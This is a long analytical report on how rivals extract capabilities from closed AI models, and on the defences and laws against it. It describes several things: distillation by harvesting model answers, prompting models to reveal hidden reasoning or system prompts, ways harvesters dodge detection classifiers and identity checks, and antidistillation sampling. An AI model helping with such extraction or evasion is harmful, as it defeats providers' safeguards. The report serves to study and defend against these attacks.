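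They first tried this with an open teacher model of 14 billion weights, whose full reasoning they could see. Straight after fine-tuning, the student trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse than one trained on the original. After both went through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on two sets of hard mathematics problems, and both beat a student trained only with reinforcement learning. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They could not compare the rebuilt reasoning from Gemini Flash 3.6 with the original, because Google had already closed the route to the full version.

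Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the different effects of the two kinds of training. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text lets the student solve more problems, even if only once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes those rare successes common. The reasoning in the text therefore only has to be good enough to produce an occasional success, and it doesn't need to match the teacher's actual reasoning.

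The student models that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion weights, and all the problems were mathematical. On easier school problems, rebuilt reasoning sometimes made the student forget more than the original reasoning did. A Chinese developer's model might be hundreds of times larger. It could be better at filling the gaps in a summary, or it might already know everything the summary contains. Nobody has published the experiment at that size, but the September result makes earlier tests much less reassuring, because they measured students only immediately after distillation.

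### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic responded to the recovery of hidden reasoning by restricting what customers can do with the encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if the customer has changed any of these. Harvesters commonly altered the earlier conversation to make Claude print its reasoning.

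Anthropic added a second check on some models, which lets an account use the reasoning inside a block only if it created the block or is linked to the account that did. A harvester that loses an account then can't simply carry its saved sessions to the next one. The two checks differ in their dates and in the models they cover.

| Model | Check on earlier conversation | Block works only for linked accounts |
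|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | all accounts | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | all accounts | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | accounts created since 31 August 2026 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | accounts created since 31 August 2026 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | accounts created since 31 August 2026 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | accounts created since 31 August 2026 | yes |

Plenty of ordinary software edits ongoing conversations. An agent that works for hours may shorten its history to save money, or add and remove tools as the task changes. Developers of such software have to rewrite it or let the API drop the affected reasoning blocks. If the API drops them, the model continues without that reasoning, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for. Anthropic offers replacement features for the most common edits, and says unchanged conversations are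 cheaper and faster because the API can reuse stored results more often.

Anthropic has not published figures on how much harvesting the change prevented. It started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but the exemption for older accounts gives resellers a reason to keep old accounts open. The change also does not address summaries, so a company that used the weakness Javaheri and colleagues found could continue to do so.

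### Classifiers that spot harvesting

A classifier here is a program that estimates whether a request or an account belongs to a harvesting campaign. CNAS groups the evidence a classifier can use into prompt content, the identity behind the account, the network the request comes from, and the account's behaviour over time. For example, thousands of accounts sending requests built from the same template would be suspicious even if each request looked harmless.

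A single request usually looks harmless. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the steps of a proof, who could equally be a researcher or a harvester. They suggest that providers look for related requests across many accounts, but they think existing systems of this kind mostly detect campaigns after they have ended. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though only after it had become very large.

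Harvesters can make the pattern harder to detect. A reseller with 20,000 accounts could collect a training set of 800,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek's, with only 40 requests per account, and CNAS describes a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts. Resellers also serve ordinary customers, so harvesting requests may be mixed with requests for translations and coding help from the same accounts.

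The harm to honest customers depends on how often the classifier is wrong, and providers don't publish that rate. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 accounts in a million belong to harvesters, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 harvesters and 9,990 honest customers, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts would belong to a harvester. A provider with many customers might therefore hesitate to close accounts based on the classifier alone.

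### Weaker answers for suspected harvesters

A provider can keep a suspicious account open but give it answers that are less useful for training. Anthropic used an undisclosed version of this defence and withdrew it in June 2026 after complaints. Secrecy is especially hard on honest customers mistaken for harvesters, because they can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary model failure. But if the provider tells customers when it weakens their answers, real harvesters also learn which of their accounts to abandon.

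Researchers have tested a related idea, in which the provider alters the wording of answers so that they remain readable but harm any model trained on them. Allouah and colleagues describe the contest mathematically. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the teacher would normally give answer $y$, and let $v(y)$ measure how much that answer would help a student. The provider's best defence, for a given limit on how far it may depart from its normal answers, is

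$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger defence. The harvester's best reply is to give the most helpful answers more weight in training:

$$\pi_{\text{effective}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{released}}(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}.$$

If a teacher would normally give a helpful answer ($v=1$) and a useless one ($v=0$) equally often, a defence with $\lambda=1$ reduces the helpful answer's share to about 27%. A harvester with $\eta=1$ brings the helpful answer's effective share back to 50%, because the two exponentials cancel. In practice, a harvester can only estimate how helpful an answer is, and it has to collect more answers to find enough good ones. Some bad answers are easy to spot, such as one in the experiments that began a problem about a spaceship and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

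Students that reweighted their training data in this way were about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that weighted every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues call this a lower bound on the leak, since their students made no new requests. On school mathematics problems, the teacher took 2.9 times as long to generate answers with the strongest existing defence and 1.6 times as long with one that Allouah and colleagues designed, which also left the reasoning more readable. No defence was best on all three measures of leakage, speed and readability.

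Javaheri and colleagues tested the best-known defence of this kind, antidistillation sampling, at three strengths. The weakest setting lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, the middle one by 30% and the strongest by 86%. A student with half a billion weights learned less from the altered answers at first, but at the two lower strengths, reinforcement learning brought it almost level with a student unaffected by the defence. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, mainly because the teacher's answers had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider could accept even the 10% loss, and customers probably wouldn't accept it either.

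### Identity checks

A provider can also verify a customer's identity by checking company records, payment details and location before granting access. These checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy somewhat, and they can exclude people who lack suitable documents or live in a country the provider doesn't serve.

Resellers help harvesters get past these checks. In China, businesses known as transfer stations sell access to American models through accounts that seem to belong to someone else. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses. Its customers pay more because of the bans but can still use the models.

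Lawful routing services unintentionally cause a similar problem. For example, OpenRouter lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter can send their requests under its own credentials, in which case the provider may not know who made them. A provider could require such services to identify every end user, but that would make them much less convenient.

Identity checks probably work best together with other limits. On the Claude models with linked accounts, for example, a banned harvester has to pay for a new account and can no longer use saved conversations. But CNAS judges from the size of the known campaigns that existing defences are insufficient, even in combination.

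### Keeping the strongest models off general sale

If only a company's staff can query a model, nobody outside the company can collect its answers. If the company also lets a few trusted partners use the model, it has far fewer accounts to watch than it would with a public release. However, these limits leave honest customers with weaker models, and the developer gives up revenue from its most valuable product.

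Withholding the strongest models also gives incomplete protection, because developers often distil them into smaller ones for sale. A customer who harvests the smaller model gets some of what it learned from the larger one. Javaheri and colleagues cite the US agencies' advisory as evidence that harvesters collect answers from smaller closed models. It is unknown whether withholding models has slowed any rival, since outsiders can't see the withheld models and so can't measure the full gap.

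Refusing questions in one field is a narrower measure. Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity questions frustrated Z.ai's attempt to harvest its answers, but they also hinder people who defend computer systems. Javaheri and colleagues consider that tradeoff sensible for such a dangerous field. Refusing ordinary programming questions would remove a main reason to buy the model.

### The blind spot at cloud hosts

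Most of these limits depend on someone looking at the requests, but the developer may see little or nothing of the requests that reach its model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many companies choose a cloud host partly for its promise of privacy. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model, for example, has good reason to want that privacy.

The cloud host can see the requests, but CNAS thinks the host has less reason to look for harvesting. A host earns money from whichever model its customers prefer, and the large American hosts also sell models by DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Privacy promises may limit how the host's staff can use the data, and the people who handle security, abuse and sales often work in separate departments. The contract may also leave unclear whether the host or the developer is responsible for stopping a harvesting campaign.

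A harvester can exploit this by querying GPT-5.5 through, for example, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. The companies could share what they see, but their lawyers worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when a provider may disclose customers' communications and records. CNAS proposes government guidance to settle both legal questions, and a shared database in which companies would exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. Social media companies already use such a system for terrorist content.

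Automatic checks avoid part of the problem because no person has to read anything. Anthropic's preserved thinking also applies to customers who use models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. It can reject an altered conversation there without revealing its subject to Anthropic. Someone still has to combine the evidence to find one campaign across thousands of separate accounts.

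### What the contracts forbid

Customers agree not to harvest a model's know-how when they accept a provider's terms. OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from reverse engineering its services and from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. An earlier version, the *Business Terms*, listed two exceptions. Customers could train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept those models to themselves, and could fine-tune models within OpenAI's service.

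Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* go further in one respect, forbidding customers to use Claude to build any competing product or service, not only to train competing models. They also ban reverse engineering, unapproved resale and helping someone else do any of these things. Under a literal reading, a company that used Claude to write the code for a rival chatbot would be in breach even if it never trained a model on Claude's output.

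The immediate remedy is to cut off access. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking these restrictions. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access, or delete the account, and decides for itself whether a breach occurred. Losing access is a serious threat to a customer whose business runs on the model, but much less of one to a harvester with thousands of false accounts, which also keeps the answers it has already collected.

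A provider can also sue for breach of contract. If the customer is a company in China that signed up under a false name, the provider would first have to prove who the customer was and then find a court able to enforce the judgment. The defendants may also be in several countries. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and the people it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

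### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law can protect know-how, but it allows much of what harvesters do. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits acquiring such information through "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty to keep it secret. Reverse engineering is not improper under the act, so a company may buy a rival's engine and take it apart to learn how it works. An inventor who wants protection from reverse engineering has to apply for a patent, which expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention.

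Querying a public chatbot resembles reverse engineering a product, which is not in itself trade secret theft. A provider's contract can forbid reverse engineering, and a customer who does it anyway is liable for breach of contract. It is less clear whether the breach also makes the reverse engineering trade secret theft. Deception, such as opening an account under a false identity, strengthens the provider's case because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret.

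Even then, the provider must show that the harvester took a secret. Its model's answers are a weak candidate because it sends them to every paying customer. Encrypted reasoning is probably a stronger one because the provider took steps to hide it. Another difficulty is that the law was written to protect know-how, whereas a distiller mostly copies capability.

The closest court cases concern OpenEvidence, an American company that sells an AI assistant to doctors. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access and then prompting the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behavior. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that it had seen nothing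 private and that prompting a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

The court never decided who was right. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence had sued, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway to continue its claims in the case against Doximity. The defendants there made much the same argument. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, they said the system prompt could hardly be secret if any member of the public could ask for it. OpenEvidence then removed its trade-secret and copyright claims from the lawsuit. Its contract claims survived a further motion to dismiss, which means the court thought them worth hearing but did not decide whether OpenEvidence should win.

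In a third lawsuit, OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity Health had put more than 600 carefully chosen questions to OpenEvidence's assistant and used the answers to build a close imitation. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but made no trade-secret claim. Steptoe suggests that this was because anyone using the assistant could see its answers. The parties told the court in October 2025 that they had settled, so this case produced no ruling on distillation either. For now, American providers have better reason to rely on their contracts than on trade-secret law.

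### NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283

Since private lawsuits can do little against companies in China, the US government has considered penalties of its own. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*) and promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them defend themselves and explore ways to hold the harvesters accountable. The memo is a statement of policy and created no new offence or penalty.

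Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026. The bill would require the Secretary of State to assess which foreign entities are extracting capabilities from American closed-source models and to publish a list of them. The government could then add those entities to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or impose sanctions that block their property and dealings. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money.

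The bill's introduction describes its target as "extracting key technical features" of American models, which is an odd description of distillation.

Placing a company on the Entity List would restrict it less than blocking sanctions would. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department does not currently count answers from an API as a controlled export. A listed company might therefore have trouble buying American chips but could still legally buy access to a model, unless the provider refused. Blocking sanctions would forbid American companies to deal with it at all. Neither penalty would stop a harvester from using a reseller's accounts, although sanctions on resellers could make that harder.

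The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April 2026, but it has not become law. PolicySoup's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* still listed it at the committee stage in August, and in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, still urged the government to pass it.

A milder proposal with no sanctions, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

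### The objection from research and open models

Distillation is a standard research tool, and critics of H.R. 8283 fear that a broad law would catch people who use it honestly. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes their main complaint that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of the providers' terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect widen federal sanctions by rewriting a clause. The critics also object that the public list of attackers could rest on AI companies' own accusations, with no independent check.

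They propose that the law apply only where someone combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction, and that the government publish a summary of its evidence for every name on the list. They also want explicit protection for safety research and open-source AI. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, used distillation to build its open Olmo 3 model.

Supporters reply that the measures target foreign adversaries. CNAS's definition covers only unauthorised access, at scale, for the benefit of a foreign adversary, and it recommends writing sanctions just as narrowly to protect legitimate research. Johnson reports that NIST would have to distinguish distillation attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers before writing its guidance. Either approach would be unlikely to affect an American institute that trains on outputs with permission.

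The reply is less reassuring for academics in China. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a model on about 5,000 of o1's answers published what it did, and its set was tiny compared with Alibaba's. The team might still count as a foreign entity that extracted an American model's capabilities. Requiring both fraud and large scale would make it much easier to distinguish such a team from a company running thousands of false accounts.

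The contracts are the more immediate problem for researchers elsewhere. If a university group fine-tunes a general-purpose model on Claude's answers and releases it, that may count as building a competing model under Anthropic's terms, whatever Congress decides. Javaheri and colleagues disclosed their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which approved publication. The arrangement worked in that case, but it gives the companies a good deal of influence over research that tests their defences.

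## What customers learn from using the model, its software and its support

A customer can also learn from a model without training another model on its answers, most directly by asking it for help with AI research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Alibaba did this as well as harvesting Claude's answers. Claude helped Alibaba develop its reinforcement learning environments and internal infrastructure for building models, and contributed to research on model architecture. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs.

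### The model as a research assistant

A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, a computer set-up where a model can attempt them, and a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. If Claude writes an environment for repairing faulty programs, Alibaba's engineers get code that they can read, correct and adapt. They can use it to train every later Qwen model, even if Anthropic closes their accounts. Unlike a distilled model, the environment is a working part of the training process, so it counts as know-how. Anthropic does not say how much of the work Claude did or how good it was. Engineers who run the code without reading it also won't learn much.

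The value of the help depends on how well current models do research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, the same one every time, ran them on a single H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They measured a model's skill as

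$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $C$ is the processor time needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 2.3, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. If that figure held for a company's own research, a team as good as those experts could get through a month of experiments in about 13 days.

It might not hold, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose results are quick and easy to check. The models have also improved more in speed than in final score. The best models' value of $m$ has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months.

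PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can do the whole job, including the programming. The agent gets a small base model, one processor and ten hours, and has to return a better model. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, gives average results for four base models with up to 4 billion weights. The overall score combines seven tests, and the table also shows two of them separately.

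| Who did the post-training | Overall | Calling software tools | Difficult user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.53 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.90 | 47.13 | 36.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.23 | 94.38 | 26.40 |
| The base models' own developers | 51.14 | 85.00 | 70.21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the gap between the base models and the versions their own developers had post-trained. This is a strong result for a licensed model, since the developers surely used far more computing than ten hours on one processor. But a test this small can't show whether an agent could manage a training run on thousands of processors.

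The companies that make these models benefit from them too. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic's staff can use a new model before any customer can, so renting Claude may only keep a follower from falling further behind.

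Anthropic nevertheless considers the help worth restricting. In a document released with Claude Fable 5 and quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it had limited the model's usefulness for building pre-training pipelines and training infrastructure. These hidden limits drew complaints in June, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

### General expertise or the maker's methods

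A rival may learn general expertise from Claude, drawn from published work, or it may learn Anthropic's own methods. The available evidence points mostly to general expertise.

*TrainExplorer* describes an agent built on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, that chose methods from a library of more than 300 published research papers. The agent had to change only one part of the training process at a time, so that it could tell what had helped. It scored 39.02, compared with 31.70 for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, and also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which had neither the library nor the procedure. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been drawing on secret OpenAI methods, one would expect it to have had an advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because Z.ai harvested Claude's answers and GLM-5.2 may owe some of its skill to them.

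Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 earlier attempts at PostTrainBench in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, while Codex usually began with a method that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small number of weights. The choice depended more on the agent than on the task. It is at most a weak clue to each company's habits, because both methods are standard and well documented, and neither is the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading developers rely on. The ten-hour limit may also have discouraged more ambitious methods.

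Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for recording its experiments, a second agent to diagnose its results, and a library of advice drawn from open-source training software. Working alone, Claude closed 48.6% of the gap between a base model and the developer's own version. It closed 66.6% with the journal and the second agent, and 75.1% when it also had the library. Public documentation evidently contained useful advice that Claude either didn't know or didn't apply unprompted.

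Customers with experienced researchers probably get more out of such an assistant. The agents changed their basic strategy only 2.1% of the time between one training run and the next. In the experiment with the added tools, Claude followed all 22 suggestions about details but none of the 21 about changing strategy. When a person told it to switch strategies halfway through, its score was up to 17.44 points higher than when it was left to continue.

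METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have little reason to redact information that any customer could get by asking Claude, so it presumably believes that customers can't get this information that way.

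General expertise can still be very useful to a newcomer. Someone whose training run shows a spike in errors could ask a model whether to intervene and get an answer based on published accounts of similar runs. This partly substitutes for working beside an experienced engineer, although the model may be wrong and lacks the experience of being responsible for a failed run. A developer that trained its model on records of its own engineers' work might also pass on some of its private methods, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish these from ordinary good advice.

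### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorised

In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document of about 14,000 tokens that Anthropic had written for training Claude. The document appeared in the output as a "soul overview". Weiss reported generating the response ten times and finding only one difference, a missing parenthesis (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model inventing the text would almost certainly have varied it more. The document was not in the system prompt either, so Claude must have memorised it during training.

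Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, confirmed the finding on X at the start of December. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* quotes her as saying that the text was "based on a real document", which Anthropic had used to train Claude, partly through supervised learning. The phrase "based on" allows for small errors in the recovered version. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that the text gives detailed guidance on Claude's character, ethics and view of itself.

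Competitors learned that Anthropic had trained Claude on a long written description of its intended character, and roughly what the description said. This revealed part of the training method, but not how often Claude saw the document, at which stages of training, or what other examples Anthropic combined it with. A team trying to copy the result would have to work those out by experiment.

The leak also lost most of its value quickly. On 21 January 2026, about seven weeks after Askell's confirmation, Anthropic published the full document, which it calls Claude's constitution. The document has more than 35,000 tokens, and Willison (2026) notes that its licence lets anyone use it for almost any purpose.

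Claude probably reproduced the text so accurately because its training included the text many times. A private memo that appeared once among trillions of training tokens would be much harder to recover. The risk is therefore greatest for documents that developers use to shape the model. Developers can protect their other internal papers by keeping them out of the training data.

### The source code of Claude Code

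Part of what customers license runs on their own computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends requests to Claude and carries out the actions Claude chooses, such as editing a file or running a test. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of software a harness and defines an agent as a model plus its harness. Anthropic normally scrambles Claude Code's source code before sending it to customers.

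On 30 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a file that could turn its scrambled code back into readable form. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this exposed over 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The discovery became public on 31 March, and Anthropic withdrew the package, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies. Anthropic told TechSpot that it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and had exposed no sensitive customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* describes an earlier exposure in 2025, so some competitors may already have seen an older version.

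The code showed in detail how Anthropic had built a successful agent. Barbaste and colleagues compared it with the code of ten other agents. Claude Code had 43 tools and loaded some of them only when needed, which left more room in the model's context for the customer's work. When the model called several tools at once, Claude Code ran safe actions, such as reading files, in parallel and made edits one at a time. It treated every tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless a programmer had marked it as safe. The code also pointed to two possible future features, Kairos and autoDream, which gave competitors some idea of Anthropic's plans.

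Most of the basic design was already public. OpenAI and Google had published the code of their own agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Alibaba had built its Qwen Code from Google's. Mini-SWE-Agent, an academic project of about 100 lines, reported solving over 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Claude Code's reported score was 72.7%. These scores show that a competitor could build a capable agent without Anthropic's code. They don't prove that Mini-SWE-Agent's code is better, because the developers measured the scores themselves and used different models. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code in commercial agents deals with things like safety, user experience and extensions.

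Competitors have copied Claude Code. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI adopted for Codex the exact names that Claude Code uses for its hooks, the points where customers can insert their own scripts. Customers need those names to write their scripts, so OpenAI didn't need the leaked code to find them. Claw Code, a community project that rebuilt Claude Code's design in other programming languages, is more closely connected to the leak. About 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub bookmarked it within days.

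A good harness is still valuable. GLM-5.2 gained over seven points on PostTrainBench when it moved from Claude Code to the harness that the *TrainExplorer* team designed for the task. Google evidently sees commercial value in harnesses too, since it began replacing the open Gemini CLI with a closed product in 2026. But Claude Code's source contains neither Claude's weights nor instructions for training them, so a competitor that copied every line could use its own model more effectively without improving the model itself.

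### Documentation, fine-tuning and engineers on site

Developers also teach customers on purpose, because customers who use a model well tend to buy more of it. Barbaste and colleagues describe four guides to building agents that Anthropic published between December 2024 and September 2025. In them, Anthropic advises programmers to give an agent a few well-chosen tools and to avoid general-purpose agent frameworks. In one, it reports that a lead agent directing several others outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but that such a system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. An outsider would have had to run expensive experiments to learn this. It is not leakage, because Anthropic chose to publish it, and competitors can read it without an account.

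Using a fine-tuning service teaches customers about post-training, though on a small scale. After several rounds of choosing examples, adjusting settings and testing the results, a customer's staff will have a sense of how many examples a task needs and when further training starts to damage the model's other skills. They can later apply those lessons to an open model. If the service includes reinforcement learning, the customer may also have to write the grader that scores the model's attempts, and will probably discover how easily a model can earn a high score without doing the job. The provider still prepares the starting model and runs the training software, so the customer sees the inputs and outputs but not the steps between them.

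Early access to a new model mainly gives a customer extra weeks to redesign its products and find the model's weaknesses before the public release. A customer that also develops models could use those weeks to decide which abilities to work on next, but the advantage largely disappears once everyone can buy the model.

Engineers whom the developer places with a customer can pass on tacit knowledge. At a bank, for example, an engineer might help staff divide a job into steps that a model can handle, write tests for the results and decide which errors a person must catch. The staff learn partly by watching, and they keep the skill after the engineer leaves. Most of what they learn is about applying a model. An engineer who specialises in this work may know little about pre-training, and is normally bound to keep the employer's methods confidential.

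The risk is greater when the customer trains models of its own. An engineer who helps such a customer design tasks and graders for a customised model also teaches the customer skills it can use on its next independent model, even if neither side mentions a trade secret. A confidentiality clause can forbid the engineer from sharing a list of data suppliers, but it is much harder to write one that covers judgement about which tasks are worth training on.

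## What partners learn when they hold the weights or the research rights

A partner that runs a licensed model in its own data centre can study the model in ways that no API customer can. It can read the architecture straight from the files, including the number of layers, their widths and the number of experts, and can look up the model's width and total size in minutes. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues spent up to $800 on requests to find a single model's width, and Li, using trivia questions, could estimate a closed model's total size only to within a factor of about three.

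### What the weights add

The partner also gets much more information from each token the model produces. An API customer who receives one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 learns at most $\log_2 100{,}000$ bits, or about 17, and learns that much only if the model considered every token equally likely. The average is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and it is usually far lower. If a model would continue a proof with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%, the word that the customer sees carries only 1.3 bits on average.

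The partner sees all 100,000 probabilities after running the model once. To estimate just one of them by sampling, an API customer would need about

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

requests, where $p$ is the probability and $r$ is the relative error the customer will accept. For an error of 10%, a token with a probability of 10% takes 900 requests. A token with a probability of one in a million takes 100 million.

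The final layer computes all 100,000 numbers from the hidden vector, so they carry less information than 100,000 independent numbers would. MAI-Base-1, the base model behind Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens and a width of 6,656, so 6,656 numbers determine all 200,019 probabilities. At 16 bits each, those 6,656 numbers take up about 106,000 bits, compared with at most 18 for the token itself. But much of this information may not help a student model much. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen models on a teacher's full probabilities, the larger students gained almost nothing in mathematics.

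The partner's other advantages are probably worth more. It can record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. MAI-Base-1, which has 78 layers, produces about 519,000 of these numbers per token. Engineers can use them to learn which parts of a model respond to which kinds of input, or to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one layer by layer. Because the model runs on the partner's own machines, the partner can also read its full reasoning, which API providers encrypt.

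A partner that holds the weights can also alter the model by removing layers, storing the weights less precisely to save memory, or training it to stop refusing certain requests. It can continue reinforcement learning on the teacher model itself instead of starting with a weaker student. The developer sees none of this work, so it has to rely on the contract to limit what the partner does.

### What the weights leave out

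A model's weights do not record why the developer chose a design. In MAI-Base-1, each expert takes in 3,072 numbers, although the proportions of the other models in the same family imply 3,328. Microsoft AI changed the figure because its communication software needs a multiple of 512. Someone with only the weights would see the unusual figure and might suspect that it reflected a discovery about model quality.

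The finished model files also don't include the results of the experiments behind the design or the number of training tokens. Microsoft AI tested its proposed changes on models with 12 to 78 layers. It usually trained the models in its architecture tests on 100 to 200 tokens per active weight, but trained its main models on 500 to 1,000.

Some of the recipe affects the model only during training. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the developer has to stop the model from sending most tokens to a few experts, usually by adding a penalty for uneven use. Microsoft AI found that the choice of penalty mattered much less than how it counted each expert's use. Either of two methods worked well when it counted across the whole batch of training text. It also found that its comparisons could change if the software discarded tokens whenever an expert was full. A partner with the weights could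 see the experts but might still have to rediscover these training details.

A partner that holds the weights can learn something about the training data. A model memorises parts of its training text, and the partner can search for them with no limit on requests. But the partner would recover scattered passages, not the list of sources, their proportions or the rules for cleaning the text.

Companies have long been able to study open weights, but papers can teach them more about training. Microsoft AI, for example, took a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek's published work, and it could not have learned that method from DeepSeek's open weights.

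### The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the best-documented case of a partner with rights to both weights and research methods. Microsoft obtained exclusive access to GPT-3 in 2020, according to the IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law. The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

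| What the October 2025 terms covered | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|
| Confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI |
| Architecture, weights, code for running and fine-tuning models, data-centre technology | Microsoft keeps these rights when the research rights end |
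| Consumer hardware | no rights |

The research rights also cover models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Under these terms, OpenAI can keep a strong model from its competitors by not selling it, but not from Microsoft.

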